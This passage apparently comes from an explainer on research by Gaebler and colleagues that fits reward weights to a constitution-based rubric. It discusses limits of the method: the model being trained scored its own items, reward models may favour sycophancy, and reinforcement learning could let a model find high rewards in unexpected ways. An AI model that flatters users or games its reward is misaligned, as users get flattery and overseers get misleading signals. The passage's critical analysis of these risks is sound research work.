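Another difficulty is that Gemma, the model being trained, also scored the items and ranked the responses. The fitted weights therefore describe Gemma's interpretation of the constitution, which may differ from what Anthropic meant or what people would choose. If Gemma scores flattery as kindness, the same error can affect its rankings. The fit would then look good, but the positive weight on kindness would partly reward flattery.

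An investigator could break this circle by having people rank some of the same responses and a different model score the items, then checking which weights change. In a related comparison, Gaebler and colleagues correlated their reward's rankings with those of existing reward models. On the helpfulness and harm prompts, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with existing models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS, the correlations were only 0.35–0.45. The researchers caution that closer agreement isn't necessarily better, because existing reward models may favour sycophancy.

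The training method also applied less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning would. The researchers chose from fixed pools of responses, many of them generated to differ on the behaviour being tested, and ran each setting once. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and can find ones that earn a high reward in unexpected ways. Such training could also change a quality that none of the 89 items measures, and the rubric would not show the change because that quality has no weight to check.
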